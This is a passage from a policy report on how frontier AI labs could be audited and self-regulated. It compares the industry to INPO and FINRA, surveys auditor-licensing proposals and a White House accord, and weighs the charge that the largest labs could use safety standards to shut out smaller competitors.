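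INPO keeps the detailed results from the public. It reports them to the plant's senior managers, and the industry's chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, where an executive with a poor grade has to face people who understand what it means. The engineers on the team also bring good ideas back to their own companies, which is one of the aims in the nuclear industry.

Operators face financial and legal pressure as well as embarrassment. Federal rules require them to insure against the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a plant after an accident, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can inspect plants itself, fine their owners and close them. An agreement with INPO lets it see evaluation results without routinely publishing them. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep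 some INPO reports from the public, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and customarily kept such reports private.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much peer pressure can depend on a regulator. INPO had criticised it repeatedly during the 1980s without getting the problems fixed. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

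| Support | FINRA | INPO | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason members cannot easily leave | The law requires membership | Insurance and pressure from the whole industry | None reported |
| A government regulator behind it | The SEC | The NRC | None, after the draft order stalled |
| A financial penalty for poor results | Fines | Higher premiums | None reported |
| Examiners from rival firms | No, its own staff | Yes | Not reported |

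Frontier labs share one incentive with nuclear operators, who feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant. The Hugging Face incident likewise brought political pressure on labs that had no part in it. But in 1979 most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a company whose engineer learned a neighbour's methods could not use them to take its customers. An AI lab could use a rival's training methods that way. The new authority would therefore need stricter rules than INPO's for reviewers from rival companies, although it would have less support.

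### Licensed auditors and the White House Accord

A legislature could provide some of the missing support by letting a public authority control who audits the labs. Lawmakers use the term "verification organisation" for a private auditor that the state licenses or registers. The proposals differ mainly in what the state controls.

In its original form, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a legal defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. That defence is valuable, so if developers can choose which body to pay for certification, the bodies may compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies faced this criticism after the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies that issued risky securities had paid for their ratings.

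The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register does not oblige any lab to hire an auditor, so it works best alongside a law that does. Illinois' SB 315 is one such law, requiring large frontier developers to obtain independent audits.

The federal FRONTIER Act also relies on verification organisations. Its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, who was also behind the June draft on licensing auditors through CAISI, outlined a revised version on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues report that it would set minimum federal rules and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. They think federal legislation has poor odds if only a few months remain to act, and are more hopeful about the states. On 18 November, a report for California's governor called for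 independent monitors inside labs and for power to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on its recommendations with the legislature from January.

Under most of these plans, the lab would still choose and pay its auditor. In a brokered review, the state could license reviewers, the broker could pick two with no ties to either lab, and both labs could pay into a common account. If a reviewer leaked files or invented results, the state could withdraw the licence, a penalty that isn't available under a private contract alone.

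Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and each company can arrange its own assessments. OpenAI cites it in support of its four embedded assessments. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not Altman's earlier pledge. If he is right, a company could keep its promise to the White House while giving its evaluators much less access than an employee has.

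| Question | METR and other embedded evaluators | Planned Standards Authority | Verification organisations | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the material? | The evaluator, usually on the lab's premises | Not settled; perhaps auditors it certifies | A licensed or registered auditor | An auditor or evaluator that works with the company |
| On what terms? | A separate agreement with each lab | Standards set by the authority | The law and a contract with the developer | Whatever the company and auditor agree |
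| Who examines it? | The evaluator's staff, often with AI tools | Outside auditors, as reported | The auditor | The auditor |
| Who decides disagreements? | Nobody with authority over two rival labs | Not reported | Regulators and courts decide whether a developer obeyed the law | Nobody above the company |
| Who learns the result? | The lab, and the public subject to redactions | Not reported | The developer, and whoever the law names | Whoever the company and auditor agree to tell |

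### The charge of entrenchment

Critics fear that the largest labs will use safety standards to keep competitors out. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson made the charge of "moat-digging" over the antitrust exemption, and it also applies to a standards body that three leading companies design for themselves.

One concern is that audits would cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $1 million audit would cost a lab that earns $10 billion a year 0.01% of its revenue, but a start-up that earns $10 million would spend 10%. The members could also require tests that suit their own methods. For example, a developer that publishes open models might fail a test that assumes the company can monitor every user.

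Self-regulators have abused their position before. The New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two Texas dealers who were not members, without giving the dealers an explanation or a hearing. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange had violated antitrust law, because its duty to regulate its members did not excuse such treatment of outsiders.

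Supporters of common standards can reply that small companies also suffer without them. A start-up with a careful safety programme has no simple way to prove this to a bank, while a famous lab can rely on its reputation. Rules can also exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier, which would spare most start-ups the cost of an audit. And the first tests are difficult to write without the leading labs' expertise.

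That reply is persuasive if the authority opens membership to any developer on equal terms, publishes its standards and gives outsiders a hearing before it rejects them. It is much weaker if the founders keep control of certification, because they could exclude troublesome auditors as well as competitors. If METR published a damaging report on a founder, it would need to know that the founder had no vote on whether METR kept its certificate.
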